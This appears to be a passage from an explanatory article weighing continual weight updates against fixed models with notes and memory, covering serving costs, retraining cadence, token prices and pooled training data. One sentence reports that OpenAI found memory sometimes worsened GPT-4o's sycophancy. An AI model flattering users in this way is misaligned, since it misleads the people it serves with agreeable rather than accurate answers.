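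Answering requests also gets more expensive. A processor normally serves many people at once with the same weights, but each active user's adapter has to be in its fast memory, and 200 adapters take up 34 gigabytes. Providers would also save less by reusing calculations on text that many requests share, such as standard instructions, because each adapter changes the results. They would have to run the tests on every version, and retrain all million adapters whenever the developer releases a better model.

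### Retraining occasionally and keeping notes

Many of these problems are smaller if the weights stay fixed between releases. The developer can retrain a few times a year on a checked mixture of old and new data, run the full set of safety tests, and use memory features for local knowledge. Gradient Flow favours notes and revised instructions for now because they are comparatively cheap and people can inspect, approve and reverse them. It expects regular weight updates to be adopted first in valuable, high-volume work with clear feedback, which describes code completion well.

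Lambert objects on different grounds, comparing continual learning with social media, where fast, personal feedback to a company's algorithms has already done harm. Transformer quotes him as preferring that companies not offer it to the public at all under their present incentives. His worry also applies to memory features, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

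The main economic argument for changing the weights is that otherwise a model has to reread its notes every time. For most firms, that costs very little. Random Chaos gives Composer 2.5's price as $0.50 per million input tokens. At that price, a firm that processes 1,000 invoices a month would pay $1 a month for the model to read 2,000 tokens of notes with each one. Reading 200,000 tokens of old correspondence with each invoice would cost $100 a month, and training might then start to save money.

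Weight updates are more useful for skills that nobody can write down, such as the bookkeeper's sense that a dispute is coming. But one firm has few disputes to train on. Pooling examples from many firms would provide much more training data, even if each extra firm adds less than the last, as Patel suspects. What a model learns from pooled examples, though, is no longer specific to one firm, so the developer can put it into the next release.
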